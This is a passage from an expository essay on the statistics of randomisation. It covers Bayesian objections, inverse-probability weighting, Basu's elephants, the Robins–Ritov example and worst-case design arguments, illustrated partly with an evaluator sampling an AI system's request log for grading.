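Larry Wasserman came to accept part of this argument. In 2008 he listed randomised experiments among the great contributions of statistics to science, and complained that such ideas had no real place in Bayesian inference. Andrew Gelman had recently raised similar objections in the voice of an imaginary anti-Bayesian, and Kadane (2008), in *Comment on Article by Gelman*, replied that it was "just not true" that Bayesianism and randomisation were incompatible. By 2013 Wasserman was saying that randomising makes the posterior much less sensitive to the prior, and that most practical Bayesians would value this. Gelman agreed but would have written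 "sensitive to the model", because the assumptions about how the data arise matter as well as the prior. He also noted that a survey's initial random sample doesn't stay random, because the people who fail to respond are not a random subset.

This is compatible with Kasy's proof. A Bayesian who has one exact prior gains nothing from learning that other priors would have led to the same answer. People who can't settle on a prior do benefit, and in a large problem that is nearly everyone. Basu, whose work helped to establish the likelihood principle, was critical of randomisation, but Ghosh quotes him asking "who can be a true Bayesian and live with thousands of parameters".

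### Mixing the urn

The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who considered himself a semi-Bayesian, worried more about the likelihood than about the prior. In *Arguments for Randomizing*, he describes a bettor facing an urn that holds either 15 black balls and 35 white or 35 black and 15 white. The bettor may draw twelve balls, putting each one back, and must then bet a hundred dollars at even odds on which mix the urn holds.

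If every ball is equally likely to come up on every draw, the calculation is easy. Eight black balls and four white ones shift the odds towards the mostly black urn by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{8-4} \approx 30.$$

But suppose somebody poured the black balls in last and the bettor always takes one from the top. Eight black draws might then be just as likely from either urn, and the factor of 30 would be wrong. The bettor could put a prior on all the ways the balls might be arranged and work out the likelihood from that. Suppes says he would be uncomfortable doing so when he could insist on thorough mixing before each draw. Mixing replaces a wide spread of possible arrangements with something close to a single known distribution, and justifies treating the draws as independent.

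Suppes adds that Bayesians can accept having different priors, because enough data will usually make their conclusions converge. This does not hold in general if they disagree about the likelihood. A physical lottery gives them a likelihood they can all accept.

### Experiments to learn and experiments to prove

Savage's other reason was that more than one person is usually involved. Kadane and colleagues, as Ghosh reports, distinguish experiments to learn from experiments to prove. An experiment to learn has to satisfy only the person who designs it, while an experiment to prove must also satisfy at least one other audience, whose members may have different priors and may not trust the designer. Ghosh puts clinical trials in the second group, because a drug company has to persuade doctors, statisticians and the regulator. The Michigan doctors who randomised newborns to ECMO for the sake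 of their colleagues were also running an experiment to prove.

If an experimenter picks the assignment by hand, a sceptical reader has to ask what the experimenter knew and wanted. Kadane and colleagues think it natural for scientists to want an analysis that doesn't require judging the experimenter's motives. They propose putting the experiment on "automatic pilot", so that once it starts it follows a rule that leaves the experimenter no discretion. A lottery is one such rule, but they say there are others.

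Suppes also thinks that an announced random scheme offers some protection against the experimenter's own wishes. Designers can bias a hand-made design without noticing, but they can only break an announced random scheme deliberately. He calls the first a venial sin and the second a mortal one. A standard random design is also quick to describe, while an optimal fixed design makes sense only to a reader who has studied the prior behind it.

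Suppes thinks that randomising generally loses little accuracy. Kasy's four-unit experiment supports this only if the lottery is restricted to certain assignments. Under Kasy's prior, the best assignments have an expected error of 1.77. Choosing at random among the four assignments that treat one of the first two units and one of the last two raises the expected error to 1.91, while choosing among all six assignments with two units in each group raises it to 3.44.

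### A trial on automatic pilot

Kadane and the statistician Sedransk designed a clinical trial that assigns treatments by rule but does not give every patient a chance of every treatment. Doctors at Johns Hopkins put the design into practice. As Ghosh describes it, the organisers appoint a few experts on the disease, who agree on the outcome that patients would care about most and on a few diagnostic variables. Each expert then states how likely that outcome is under each treatment, for patients with each combination of those variables. These statements determine which treatment each expert would prefer for a given patient. When a patient arrives, the doctors look up the experts' preferred treatments and choose one at random.

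No patient therefore gets a treatment that none of the experts would have preferred. Kadane (1996), in *Bayesian Methods and Ethics in a Clinical Trial Design*, says this kind of ethical requirement creates "a very sharp dilemma" for anyone who thinks only inferences based on randomisation are valid. A trial could admit only patients suitable for every treatment, but he expects many such studies would stop early without an answer. A Bayesian can use the data from all patients, because the rule depends only on recorded variables and is therefore ignorable.

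The design still uses a lottery, but only where the experts disagree. If they all prefer the same drug for patients with low blood pressure, every such patient gets that drug, and the trial provides no direct comparison for them. The evaluator must then use a model to extrapolate from other patients, which is the weakness Rubin identified in some ignorable rules. Ghosh asks whether such protocols can yield data as robust as randomised trials do. He cites the statistician Donald Berry's argument that researchers learn just as much from these protocols, but would like to see them critically evaluated on real data from new studies.

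### Two people who disagree

*In Defense of Randomization*, by Bonassi, Nishimura and Stern, puts Savage's remark about other people into formal models. In the first, two research funders want to know whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, and think both equally likely. They can afford one observation between them, either $X_1$ or $X_2$, and only if both contribute. One funder believes that $X_1$ matches $\theta$ 90% of the time and that $X_2$ is uninformative. The other believes the reverse. Each funder values the experiment by how far it expects its beliefs to move, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior, minus 0.1 for the cost.

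Each funder then expects 0.26 from its favourite observation and −0.1 from the other, so neither will pay for the experiment that the other wants. If they choose by lot, both expect to gain as long as the probability of $X_1$ is between 0.27 and 0.73. At even odds, each expects about 0.08. Each would still prefer its own favourite, as the averaging proof implies, but no fixed choice is acceptable to both.

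The funders have alternatives to a lottery, though. If they can transfer money to each other, the one that favours $X_1$ could bear the whole cost of 0.2 and pay the other 0.08, which would again leave each with 0.08. If they expect to run many experiments, they could also take turns.

In the second model, a researcher collects data from one of two patients, and a separate decision maker uses the result to judge which of two hypotheses is true. The researcher prefers a patient who can come to the clinic to one who is housebound, and the decision maker can't tell which patients are housebound. The result points to the right hypothesis 70% of the time for a patient who can travel and 80% of the time for one who can't. Each patient independently has a 50% chance of being housebound, so the researcher finds one who can travel 75% of the time. The decision maker is therefore right 72.5% of the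 time when the researcher chooses the patient, and 75% of the time when the patient is drawn by lot. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one −2, so drawing by lot raises the expected utility from 0.175 to 0.25.

Bonassi and colleagues concede that the decision maker would do equally well by naming a patient in advance, say the first on the list, because the harm comes from the researcher's freedom to choose and any rule that removes it will help. They give two reasons to randomise anyway. First, the researcher and the decision maker may be the same person, who can't be certain that convenience had no influence on a choice that felt arbitrary. This is Savage's point about self-deception. Second, a public agency needs one published rule for all researchers, and Bonassi and colleagues find it hard to imagine one, other than a lottery, that no researcher could exploit. Choosing the first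 patient on the list, for example, gives no protection if the researcher writes the list.

Bonassi and colleagues claim that the result is the same in a variant of this model where the researcher is a doctor who chooses the patient more likely to survive, but this doesn't follow from their numbers. Averaged over the two hypotheses, both kinds of patient have a 50% chance of survival, so the doctor has no reason to prefer either. A doctor who was fairly confident in the drug would choose the more informative kind of patient, and the decision maker would do better than with a lottery. Whether someone else's discretion is harmful depends on what that person wants and believes, which the decision maker often won't know.

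### Where a Bayesian can do without the lottery

These authors think randomising is often very useful but not indispensable. Kadane and colleagues write that even a sophisticated Bayesian defence fails to establish it as a "sine qua non" of sound experiments. Suppes gives the example of experiments on perception in which five or six people each complete perhaps 10,000 trials. The theory under test already specifies how the probability of each response depends on the one before, so random sampling is not needed to supply the likelihood. A researcher who wanted to draw conclusions about all adults with normal hearing would still need a random sample of them.

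An evaluator with a log of user requests has no comparable theory of which answers fail, and so has much more to gain from random selection. But a Bayesian who draws the cases at random will not use the selection probabilities in the analysis. Kadane and colleagues reject analyses that measure how surprising the result is among all the assignments that might have occurred, because they violate the likelihood principle. So if the evaluator grades equal numbers of long and short requests and fits a single failure rate, the estimate is as wrong as before, even with a random draw within each group. Bayesians usually fix this by including in the model everything that the design used, which here means length. The evaluator could also keep the model unchanged and divide each grade by the known chance of selecting that request, so that the over-sampled long requests count for less.

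## The argument that known selection probabilities replace a model

Dividing by the selection probabilities does correct the estimate. If the evaluator draws 100 of the 1,000 long requests and 100 of the 9,000 short ones, the selection probabilities are 1/10 for long requests and 1/90 for short ones. Each failure found then counts as 10 failures in the log if the request is long and 90 if it is short. With 21 failures among the long requests and one among the short ones, the unweighted share is 11%, but the weighted total is $21 \times 10 + 1 \times 90 = 300$ failures, or 3% of the log, which is correct.

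A model with separate failure rates for long and short requests would also have given 3%. But the argument for weighting does not rely on a model of which requests fail, so it still holds when the selection probabilities depend on much more than length and nobody knows how to model the failures.

### Fixed results and a known lottery

The statisticians Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman developed this approach in the 1920s and 1930s, Fisher mainly for field experiments and Neyman for both experiments and surveys. On this view, the results are fixed and only the draw is random. The evaluator knows the probabilities of the draw because the evaluator set them.

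Fisher's best-known illustration is a woman who claims to taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenter prepares four cups each way and serves them in random order. If she can't really tell, her eight answers don't depend on the order, and only one of the 70 equally likely orders matches all of them, so a perfect score has a probability of 1/70, or about 1.4%, however she guesses. Fisher used randomisation to test whether there was any effect at all, while Neyman used it to estimate averages, as the evaluator of the log needs to do.

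Let $S_i = 1$ if the evaluator tests request $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i$ be the selection probability. The estimator that weights each result by $1/p_i$ is

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{S_i\, y_i}{p_i}.$$

It carries the names of Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, although *Estimation for multiple sampling frames* also credits Narain, who proposed it a year earlier. Only the $S_i$ are random, and the expected value of $S_i$ is $p_i$, so

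$$E[\hat F] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_i\, y_i}{p_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i = F.$$

The proof assumes nothing about how the $y_i$ were generated. The estimator would still be unbiased if failures came in clusters, if their rate drifted over time, or if an adversary had placed them before the draw.

The argument requires every $p_i$ to be above zero. If the evaluator grades only the 200 most recent requests, weighting them cannot make up for the other 9,800. An evaluator who uses a fixed list therefore has to rely on a model, however good the list is. The probabilities must also match the actual chances of being graded. If the experts skip answers that are hard to judge, those answers have a lower chance of being graded than the design specifies, and the weights are wrong.

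Being right on average also doesn't guarantee that any single estimate is close to the truth. In the example, each failure found among the short requests moves the estimate by 0.9 percentage points, and the evaluator has more than a one in three chance of finding none. The standard error is just under 1 point, compared with 1.2 for a simple random draw of 200 from the whole log. If the selection probabilities are badly chosen, every possible draw can give an estimate that is far off.

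### Basu's elephants

Basu (1971), in *The Circus Example*, tells of a circus owner who wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but would rather weigh only one. Three years ago Sambo's weight was the average for the herd, and the trainer thinks it still is, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this estimate can't be unbiased. They compromise on a lottery that picks Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4900.

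The lottery picks Sambo, and the owner plans to multiply Sambo's weight by 50. The statistician tells him to divide it by Sambo's selection probability instead, which makes the estimate for the whole herd 100/99 of Sambo's weight. The owner asks what the estimate would have been if the lottery had picked Jumbo, the big elephant, and fires the statistician when he answers 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

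Suppose that Sambo weighs 4,000 kg, still exactly the herd's average, and that Jumbo weighs 6,000 kg. The herd then weighs 200,000 kg, but the weighted estimate is 4,040 kg if the lottery picks Sambo and 29.4 million kg if it picks Jumbo. The average over all draws is correct, as the proof guarantees. Sambo contributes $0.99 \times 4{,}040 = 4{,}000$, and each of the others contributes its own weight, because multiplying by 4,900 cancels its selection probability of 1/4900. But a single draw would give the right answer only if it picked an elephant weighing 41 kg. *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) plots the estimate for every possible draw and finds it far from the truth each time.

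Ghosh thinks a classical statistician would be shocked as well, because the estimate has a huge variance. Basu's objection is more basic and again applies the conditionality principle. Once the owner has weighed Sambo, the chance that he might have weighed Jumbo gives him no information about the herd, yet the statistician's estimate depends on it. Ghosh calls such weighted estimates "repugnant to a Bayesian", but admits that in surveys the Bayesians' parametric models have not survived competition with design-based methods.

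Much of the problem is the choice of selection probabilities. When one elephant is sampled, the estimate of the total is $y_i/p_i$, which would be the same for every elephant if the probabilities were proportional to the weights. The statistician made Sambo 4,851 times as likely to be chosen as Jumbo, who is heavier. The owner doesn't know the current weights, but he could have made the probabilities proportional to the old ones. The estimate would then be the old total multiplied by the ratio of the chosen elephant's current weight to its old weight.

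Another repair is to divide by the sum of the weights. The estimate becomes

$$50 \times \frac{y_i/p_i}{1/p_i} = 50\,y_i,$$

exactly what the owner wanted to report. This is the Hájek estimator, which Datta and Polson (2022), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, discuss alongside the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is no longer exactly unbiased in general, and under this lottery it relies almost entirely on Sambo still being average.

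### A prediction and a correction for its errors

The owner can also use his records in a way that keeps the estimate unbiased. Let $m_i$ be a prediction of $y_i$, made before the draw. The total he wants is

$$\sum_i y_i = \sum_i m_i + \sum_i (y_i - m_i).$$

He already knows the first sum. The second is the total of the prediction errors, and he can estimate it as he would any other total, by weighting the errors he observes. This gives the *prediction-corrected estimator*,

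$$\hat T = \sum_i m_i + \sum_i \frac{S_i\,(y_i - m_i)}{p_i}.$$

Averaged over the draw, the second term equals $\sum_i (y_i - m_i)$, so the predictions cancel and the true total remains. This holds however bad the predictions are, as long as they don't depend on who was drawn.

To see how the predictions affect the variance, suppose the old weights averaged 3,800 kg with a standard deviation of 800 kg. Since then the elephants have gained 200 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 50 kg, and the gains are unrelated to the old weights. Sambo has gone from 3,800 to 4,000 kg and Jumbo from 5,750 to 6,000 kg. For each of the five procedures in the table, the estimates average exactly 200,000 kg over its draws.

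| Lottery and estimate (kg) | If it picks Sambo | If it picks Jumbo | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu's lottery, weighting only | 4,040 | 29,400,000 | 1,990,000 |
| Basu's lottery, old weights as predictions | 190,202 | 1,415,000 | 101,000 |
| Equal chances, weighting only | 200,000 | 300,000 | 40,000 |
| Equal chances, old weights as predictions | 200,000 | 202,500 | 2,500 |
| Equal chances, old weights entered in pounds by mistake | 200,000 | 85,000 | 48,000 |

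Good predictions reduce the standard deviation sixteenfold under the equal lottery, because the owner has to estimate only the gains, which vary much less than the weights. Under Basu's lottery, they turn an absurd answer into one that is 5% too low in 99% of draws, but the answer is still very bad in the other 1%. The predictions in pounds are more than twice as high as they should be. They introduce no bias, but they make the estimate noisier than it would be without predictions.

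The owner's original plan was to multiply Sambo's current weight by 50. Since Sambo was average three years ago, the error in this estimate is 50 times the difference between his gain and the average gain. If the owner instead draws an elephant with equal chances and uses the old weights as predictions, the error is 50 times the difference between the drawn elephant's gain and the average gain. If Sambo's gain is typical of the herd, the two plans are about equally accurate. If the trainer has been slipping him extra food, the owner's plan overstates the total, and he cannot detect this from the data. Drawing the elephant by lot removes that systematic error, with almost no loss of accuracy once the records supply the predictions. This answers Basu's practical objection, though not his objection of principle.

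In the request log, the predictions could be the scores of an automatic grader, which is how some evaluators now score AI benchmarks. But often the evaluator has no predictions yet and wants to fit a model to the graded cases. The predictions then depend on which cases were drawn, and the proof no longer holds. Aronow, Robins and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are*, solve this by splitting the data in half and using the model fitted to each half to predict the other. They prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased in samples of any size, even if the model is misspecified.

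Their setting is a trial in which each person gets the treatment with a known probability $p$, and the estimand is the average outcome if everyone were treated. For $n$ independent people, independent assignments and fixed predictions $m$, the variance of the estimator is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left\{ \mathrm{Var}[y(1)] + E\!\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\,\big(y(1)-m\big)^2\right]\right\}.$$

The first term would remain even if everybody got the treatment. The second arises because only some people are treated, and it is the only one that depends on the predictions. Setting $m = 0$ gives plain weighting, so predictions help whenever their weighted squared errors are smaller than the squared outcomes with the same weights. Aronow and colleagues suggest fitting the model by minimising an estimate of the second term. In large samples, the adjusted estimator is then at least as precise as plain weighting.

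Trialists more often adjust with an ordinary linear regression. In 2008 the statistician David Freedman criticised the practice, arguing that randomising does not justify the regression's assumptions and that adjusting can make an estimate less precise. Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, replied that a trialist can use a regression without believing its assumptions. If a separate regression is fitted in each treatment group, adjusting can't reduce precision in large samples. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) shows that Lin's method is a special case of the general method of combining predictions with weights. The errors of a fitted regression with an intercept add up to zero within its own group, so when everyone has the same chance of treatment, the weighted correction to the average prediction is zero. Lin still saw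 merit in Freedman's preference for unadjusted estimates, because they are transparent and leave no room to try several regressions and report the most favourable one.

### The Robins–Ritov example

So far a competent modeller could have matched the weighted estimate. In 1997 James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published an example in which that is much harder, and it has been the main point of dispute between the two schools since. *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) describes it as a cartoon of a simple probability survey.

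Suppose that $n$ requests arrive independently from a large stream, each with a long list of recorded features $x$. The evaluator grades each request with probability $p(x)$, where the evaluator chose the function $p$ and it never falls below some floor $d$. A request with features $x$ fails with probability $q(x)$, and the estimand is the average of $q$ over the whole stream. Forty yes-or-no features allow about a trillion combinations, so if these are about equally common, 10,000 requests will almost certainly all be different. Grades on similar requests help to predict each other if $q$ changes smoothly with the features, but if $q$ is irregular enough, a grade on one request does not help to predict the grade on any other.

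The weighted estimator is indifferent to all this. Since $y$ is 0 or 1, its variance satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat F) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,E\!\left[\frac{S\,y}{p(x)^2}\right] = \frac{1}{n}\,E\!\left[\frac{y}{p(x)}\right] \;\le\; \frac{1}{nd}.$$

The standard error is therefore at most $1/\sqrt{nd}$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $d = 0.1$, that is about 0.03, whether there are four features or four thousand. Aronow and colleagues also give a confidence interval that is valid at any sample size,

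$$\hat F \pm \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2nd^2}}.$$

For 95% confidence and the same numbers, this is plus or minus 0.14. The usual normal approximation gives at most 0.06, so an evaluator who wants a guarantee that doesn't rely on a large sample must accept an interval more than twice as wide.

A Bayesian whose prior for $q$ doesn't involve $p$ can do much worse. The selection rule is ignorable, so the posterior is the same whether or not the evaluator knows $p$. In *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2012) show how misleading this posterior can be with a single feature, a number between 0 and 1. They divide the range into so many short intervals that almost none contains two requests. The selection probability is 3/4 in one half of each interval and 1/4 in the other, and the order varies haphazardly between intervals.

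Now compare two worlds. In the first, every request fails with probability 5/8. In the second, each request's failure probability happens to equal its selection probability. With 16,000 requests, the expected results are:

| Failure probability | Failures among requests with $p = 3/4$ | Failures among requests with $p = 1/4$ | Raw share | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/8 everywhere | 3,750 of 6,000 graded | 1,250 of 2,000 graded | 62.5% | 62.5% |
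| Equal to $p$ | 4,500 of 6,000 graded | 500 of 2,000 graded | 62.5% | 50% |

An analyst who ignores the selection probabilities sees 5,000 failures in 8,000 grades in both worlds, with no visible pattern along the range. If the analyst's prior treats the intervals as unrelated, the posterior is centred near 62.5% with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, even though the true rate in the second world is 50%. The weighted estimator has a standard error of at most 1.6 points, which is small enough to tell the two worlds apart.

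Aronow and colleagues stress that an analyst of any school has a serious problem without the selection probabilities. They draw on Robins and Ritov's theorem that, with a continuous covariate and no further assumptions, no estimator can be *uniformly consistent* if those probabilities are unknown. This means that no sample size is large enough to guarantee a small error whatever the truth is, even if the analyst has recorded everything that influenced the selection. They conclude that randomised trials are special even among studies with no hidden confounders, because researchers know the probabilities only in a trial or something very like one.

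They also ran simulations. In the hardest one, the treatment has no effect, but the chance of receiving it alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 over 100 times as many intervals as there are people, and the chance of a positive outcome alternates in step with it. A direct comparison of the groups would find positive outcomes in 82% of the treated and 18% of the untreated, an apparent effect of 64 percentage points. The weighted estimator had a root mean squared error of 2.8 points with 1,000 people and 0.27 points with 100,000. Matching people on their true treatment probabilities worked about as well, so the accuracy comes from using the known probabilities rather than from one particular formula.

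In the same simulations, with 1,000 people and a smooth relationship, correcting the predictions of a random forest (a standard machine-learning method) reduced the error from 2.5 points to 2.2. In the alternating case, where the forest could learn nothing useful, the same adjustment doubled the error from 2.8 points to 5.6.

These alternating patterns are artificial, and the number of intervals has to grow with the sample to keep the analyst from detecting the pattern. Ritov and colleagues accept that a Bayesian can do better than the weighted estimator if the response is smooth enough. Aronow and colleagues think that something close to the hard case arises in industry, when recommender systems assign treatments using complicated functions of many inputs, so that similar users get very different treatment probabilities.

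### The Bayesian replies

One reply, based on the table of two worlds, is that an analyst who sorted the graded requests by selection probability would see that 75% of one group had failed and 25% of the other. The economist Christopher Sims, who debated the example with Robins and Larry Wasserman, argued similarly that a Bayesian need not ignore the probabilities. Someone who thinks that $q$ may be related to $p$ should include that possibility in the prior, and can then learn the relation from the data. This defends Bayesian inference in general, but only by accepting that a good answer here has to use the selection probabilities.

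Ritov and colleagues doubt that everyone could honestly hold such a prior. They imagine a statistician who wants to know how many students at a university are firstborn. The university drew the sample for a survey of academic interests, using everything it knows about its students. The statistician sees the students' records and forms a prior about who is firstborn. Ritov and colleagues think that if this prior simply expresses the statistician's beliefs, then learning the selection probabilities shouldn't change it. A Bayesian of this kind is stuck with the posterior that ignores those probabilities.

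A more pragmatic Bayesian can choose the prior to get a good result. In a simplified version with a finite list of cases, Ritov and colleagues centre the prior for each case's failure probability on a logistic curve in $1/p_i$,

$$m_\tau(i) = \frac{e^{\tau/p_i}}{1+e^{\tau/p_i}},$$

and let the data determine $\tau$. The best-fitting $\tau$ is the one that makes

$$\sum_{i\ \text{graded}} \frac{y_i - m_\tau(i)}{p_i} = 0.$$

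The left-hand side is the correction term of the prediction-corrected estimator. Since it is zero, the Bayesian's average prediction agrees with the survey statistician's weighted estimate, up to sampling error, but takes more steps to obtain. The same posterior can also be badly wrong about other quantities, such as the failure rate among requests with a selection probability above some level. Ritov and colleagues think the Bayesian approach is not worth these drawbacks when the weighted estimator is available.

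They make an important concession to the other side by proving that whenever a uniformly good estimator exists, the Bayesian's posterior also converges to the truth at the same rate, except on a set of possibilities to which the prior gave probability zero. Bayesians therefore have nothing to regret by their own standards. The example works only because the analyst had ruled out the true state.

Two functions can be strongly correlated even when their causes are unrelated. A Bayesian might argue that $p$ came from budgets and $q$ from how the system works, but that doesn't rule out a correlation between them. Ritov and colleagues illustrate this with two pictures taken at random from a small collection that comes with Matlab, one of a simulated jet of fluid and the other of a spine. They added noise to the first and tried to recover a weighted sum of its pixels, using the brightness of the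 second as the weights. A Bayesian estimate that treated the pixels as independent had a mean squared error for the picture itself about 65% below that of the raw noisy image. For the weighted sum, however, its root mean squared error was 19.0, against 1.04 for simply using the noisy pixels. The pictures are unrelated, but each has large light and dark areas, which easily line up by chance.

Linero (2021), in *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior*, makes the case against ignoring the probabilities in Bayesian terms. For the selection rule to cancel, it isn't enough that the rule uses only recorded data. The prior must also treat the parameters of the selection rule as independent of those of the outcomes. Linero asks what this second condition implies about *selection bias*, the gap between the failure rate among graded cases and the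 rate among all cases. In the notation used here, the gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(q(x),\,p(x)\big)}{E[p(x)]}.$$

In the second world above, it is $(1/16)/(1/2) = 1/8$, exactly the 12.5 points by which the raw share was wrong.

If the prior draws $q$ and $p$ independently and there are many features, their covariance is almost certain to be tiny, just as two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular. Linero shows that in a linear model with $P$ unrelated features, the prior standard deviation of the bias shrinks as $1/\sqrt{P}$. For a common type of smooth prior, it shrinks exponentially. So an analyst who thought the prior was vague has actually assumed, with great confidence, that there is hardly any selection bias. That confidence grows with each extra feature recorded, although the definition of the bias doesn't depend on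 which features are recorded.

The data may be unable to correct this. Linero simulated studies with 200 people, 1,000 features and a treatment whose true effect was 2. When the features that raised the dose also affected the outcome, 95% intervals from the independent prior contained the true effect 12% of the time in one setting and never in another. Intervals from a prior that allowed for selection bias contained it 95% and 96% of the time. The independent prior had the smaller error when there was no selection bias, as expected when a strong assumption is true.

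Linero proposes adding a term to the outcome model that depends on the selection probability. Because $p(x)$ is a single number however many features there are, the analyst can learn how failures vary with it from a modest number of grades. The term can be $1/p$, which imitates weighting, or a flexible curve. In simulations with known probabilities, a model without such a term did well with five features but broke down with twenty. The flexible curve generally gave smaller errors than $1/p$, so a Bayesian can use the probabilities to do better than imitating weighting. Linero admits having no general principle for deriving such priors, and finds that omitting the term does less harm when the features are strongly related to each other.

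This partly answers the story of the firstborn students. The statistician may have no view about how birth order relates to the survey's selection probabilities, but that is very different from being nearly certain that they are unrelated. The independent prior is even harder to defend when evaluating an AI system. Evaluators usually raise the selection probability of requests that they expect to fail, so a prior that makes $q$ independent of $p$ amounts to assuming that they have no idea which requests will fail.

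Datta and Polson describe two other Bayesian treatments of the example. One groups the cases into bins and smooths across them, and the other is a hierarchical model that Li published in 2010. Ritov and colleagues object that Li's estimator is reliable only when the graded cases have the same average outcome as all the cases, in which case there is no selection bias to correct.

Weighting and Linero's repair both require that someone kept the probabilities. Aronow and colleagues point out that companies whose systems assign treatments partly at random generally don't keep them. Analysts then try to adjust for the system's inputs, which can fail badly even if they have every input. Aronow and colleagues say it would be enough to store one number for each case in the sample, the probability with which the system made its choice.

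## The worst-case argument for randomising, and the problem of the bad draw

Kasy proves that some fixed assignment has the lowest average error under the experimenter's own prior. An experimenter who doubts the prior may care more about how large the error could get than about its average. By that standard, the assignment Kasy recommends for his four units can be the worst of all the equal splits.

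### A response that defeats the best assignment

The four units have covariate values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Kasy recommends treating either the middle two or the outer two, which cancels any straight-line trend. He admits that one could construct other models that partly reverse his ranking of the fixed assignments. Here is one:

$$Y_i = (x_i - 1.5)^2 + d_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Without the treatment, the expected outcomes are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25. Treating the middle two units compares two low ones with two high ones, so the bias is −2 and the mean squared error is $1 + 2^2 = 5$. Apart from treating the outer two units, every other equal split puts one high and one low unit in each group, so it has no bias and a mean squared error of 1.

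| Assignments | Straight line, $x + d$ | Bend, $(x-1.5)^2 + d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0110, 1001 | 1 | 5 |
| 1010, 0101 | 2 | 1 |
| 1100, 0011 | 5 | 1 |
| Random choice within pairs (the first four) | 1.5 | 3 |
| Random choice among all six | 2.67 | 2.33 |

Each restriction on the lottery reduces the error under the straight line but increases it under the bend, from 2.33 for all six assignments to 3 for pairwise randomisation and 5 for the recommended pair. So the ranking of the lotteries depends on the model, although Kasy found the same ranking under both of his.

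This function was chosen to make one assignment perform badly, and a different function would do the same to another. A worst-case comparison deliberately uses the least favourable function for each design, because its purpose is to measure how badly each can perform.

### How much worse a fixed assignment can be

Suppose there are $n$ units, half of them treated, and the experimenter subtracts the untreated group's mean from the treated group's. Let $g_i$ be unit $i$'s expected response minus the average response of all $n$ units, and let $u_i$ be $+1$ for a treated unit and $-1$ for an untreated one. The bias is

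$$b = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\, g_i.$$

Write $G$ for the sum of the $g_i^2$, which measures how much the units differ. For a fixed assignment, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$b^2 \;\le\; \frac{4}{n^2}\cdot n\cdot G = \frac{4G}{n}.$$

The bias reaches this limit when every treated unit lies the same distance above the average and every untreated unit the same distance below it, or the other way round.

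Now let the experimenter choose at random among all the equal splits. Each $u_i^2$ is 1. If one unit is treated, then $n/2 - 1$ of the other $n-1$ units are treated too and $n/2$ are not, so the average of $u_i u_j$ for two different units is $-1/(n-1)$. The $g_i$ add up to zero, which makes the sum of $g_i g_j$ over all pairs of different units equal to $-G$. Therefore

$$E[b^2] = \frac{4}{n^2}\left(G + \frac{G}{n-1}\right) = \frac{4G}{n(n-1)}.$$

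The worst squared bias of a fixed assignment is $n-1$ times as large as under randomisation. In the four-unit example $G$ is 4, so the worst squared bias is 4 for the fixed assignment and 4/3 under randomisation. Adding the noise of 1 gives the errors of 5 and 2.33. The bend is the worst response of its size for the assignment 0110. If the treatment helps some units more than others, the algebra still holds, with the average of each unit's two potential outcomes as its response.

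The gap between the worst-case biases of fixed and randomised assignment widens as the sample grows. If the responses have standard deviation $s$, a fixed assignment can have a bias of $2s$ however many units there are. Under complete randomisation (a random choice among all equal splits) of $n$ units, the root mean squared bias is $2s/\sqrt{n-1}$, or $0.14s$ with 200 units.

No lottery over equal splits has a better worst case than complete randomisation. For any single assignment, the squared bias averaged over every possible ordering of the responses among the units is $4G/(n(n-1))$, and the same is true of any lottery over such assignments. At least one ordering must therefore give an expected squared bias at least as large as this average. Under complete randomisation, the expected squared bias equals the average for every ordering, so its worst case is no larger. This proof uses the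 fact that the highest of several numbers is at least their average, whereas Kasy's used the fact that the lowest is at most their average.

Kallus (2017), in *Optimal a priori balance in the design of controlled experiments*, proves a more general version. Among designs that split the units evenly and then decide by chance which group gets which treatment, complete randomisation has the smallest worst-case variance if we assume nothing about how outcomes depend on covariates. A design that fixes the split and flips a coin for the labels has a worst-case variance $n-1$ times as large. The coin flip only changes the sign of the bias, so Kasy's toss between 0110 and 1001 gives no protection against the bend.

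The same algebra works for sampling. In the log of 10,000 requests, a fixed list of 200 can have a squared error 9,999 times the expected squared error of a random draw of the same size. This happens if every request on the list is a failure and no other request is. The evaluator then reports a failure rate of 100% when the true rate is 2%, whereas a random draw would have a standard error of about one percentage point.

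### What a designer assumes by balancing

Nobody expects a list to coincide with the failures in that way, and Kallus's example for experiments is equally strange. The outcomes alternate between a high and a low value down the list of units. He constructs the covariates so that treating every second unit gives the best possible balance in the covariate means but puts all the high outcomes in one group. With 128 units, the variance of the estimate is 0.031 under complete randomisation, 0.033 with randomisation within eight blocks and 0.063 with randomisation within matched pairs. If the experimenter keeps redrawing until the covariate means are almost perfectly balanced, the variance is 4.

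Kallus grants that this construction looks contrived, but argues that anyone who calls it contrived must have some idea of what an ordinary response looks like, and so is assuming some structure. He then works out which assumption makes each familiar design optimal. If the response is assumed only to be bounded, it is optimal to match units with identical covariates and randomise the rest. If there is a limit on how fast the response can change with the covariates, so that similar units have similar responses, the best single splits are matched pairs. If the response is linear, the best split minimises the distance between the groups' covariate means.

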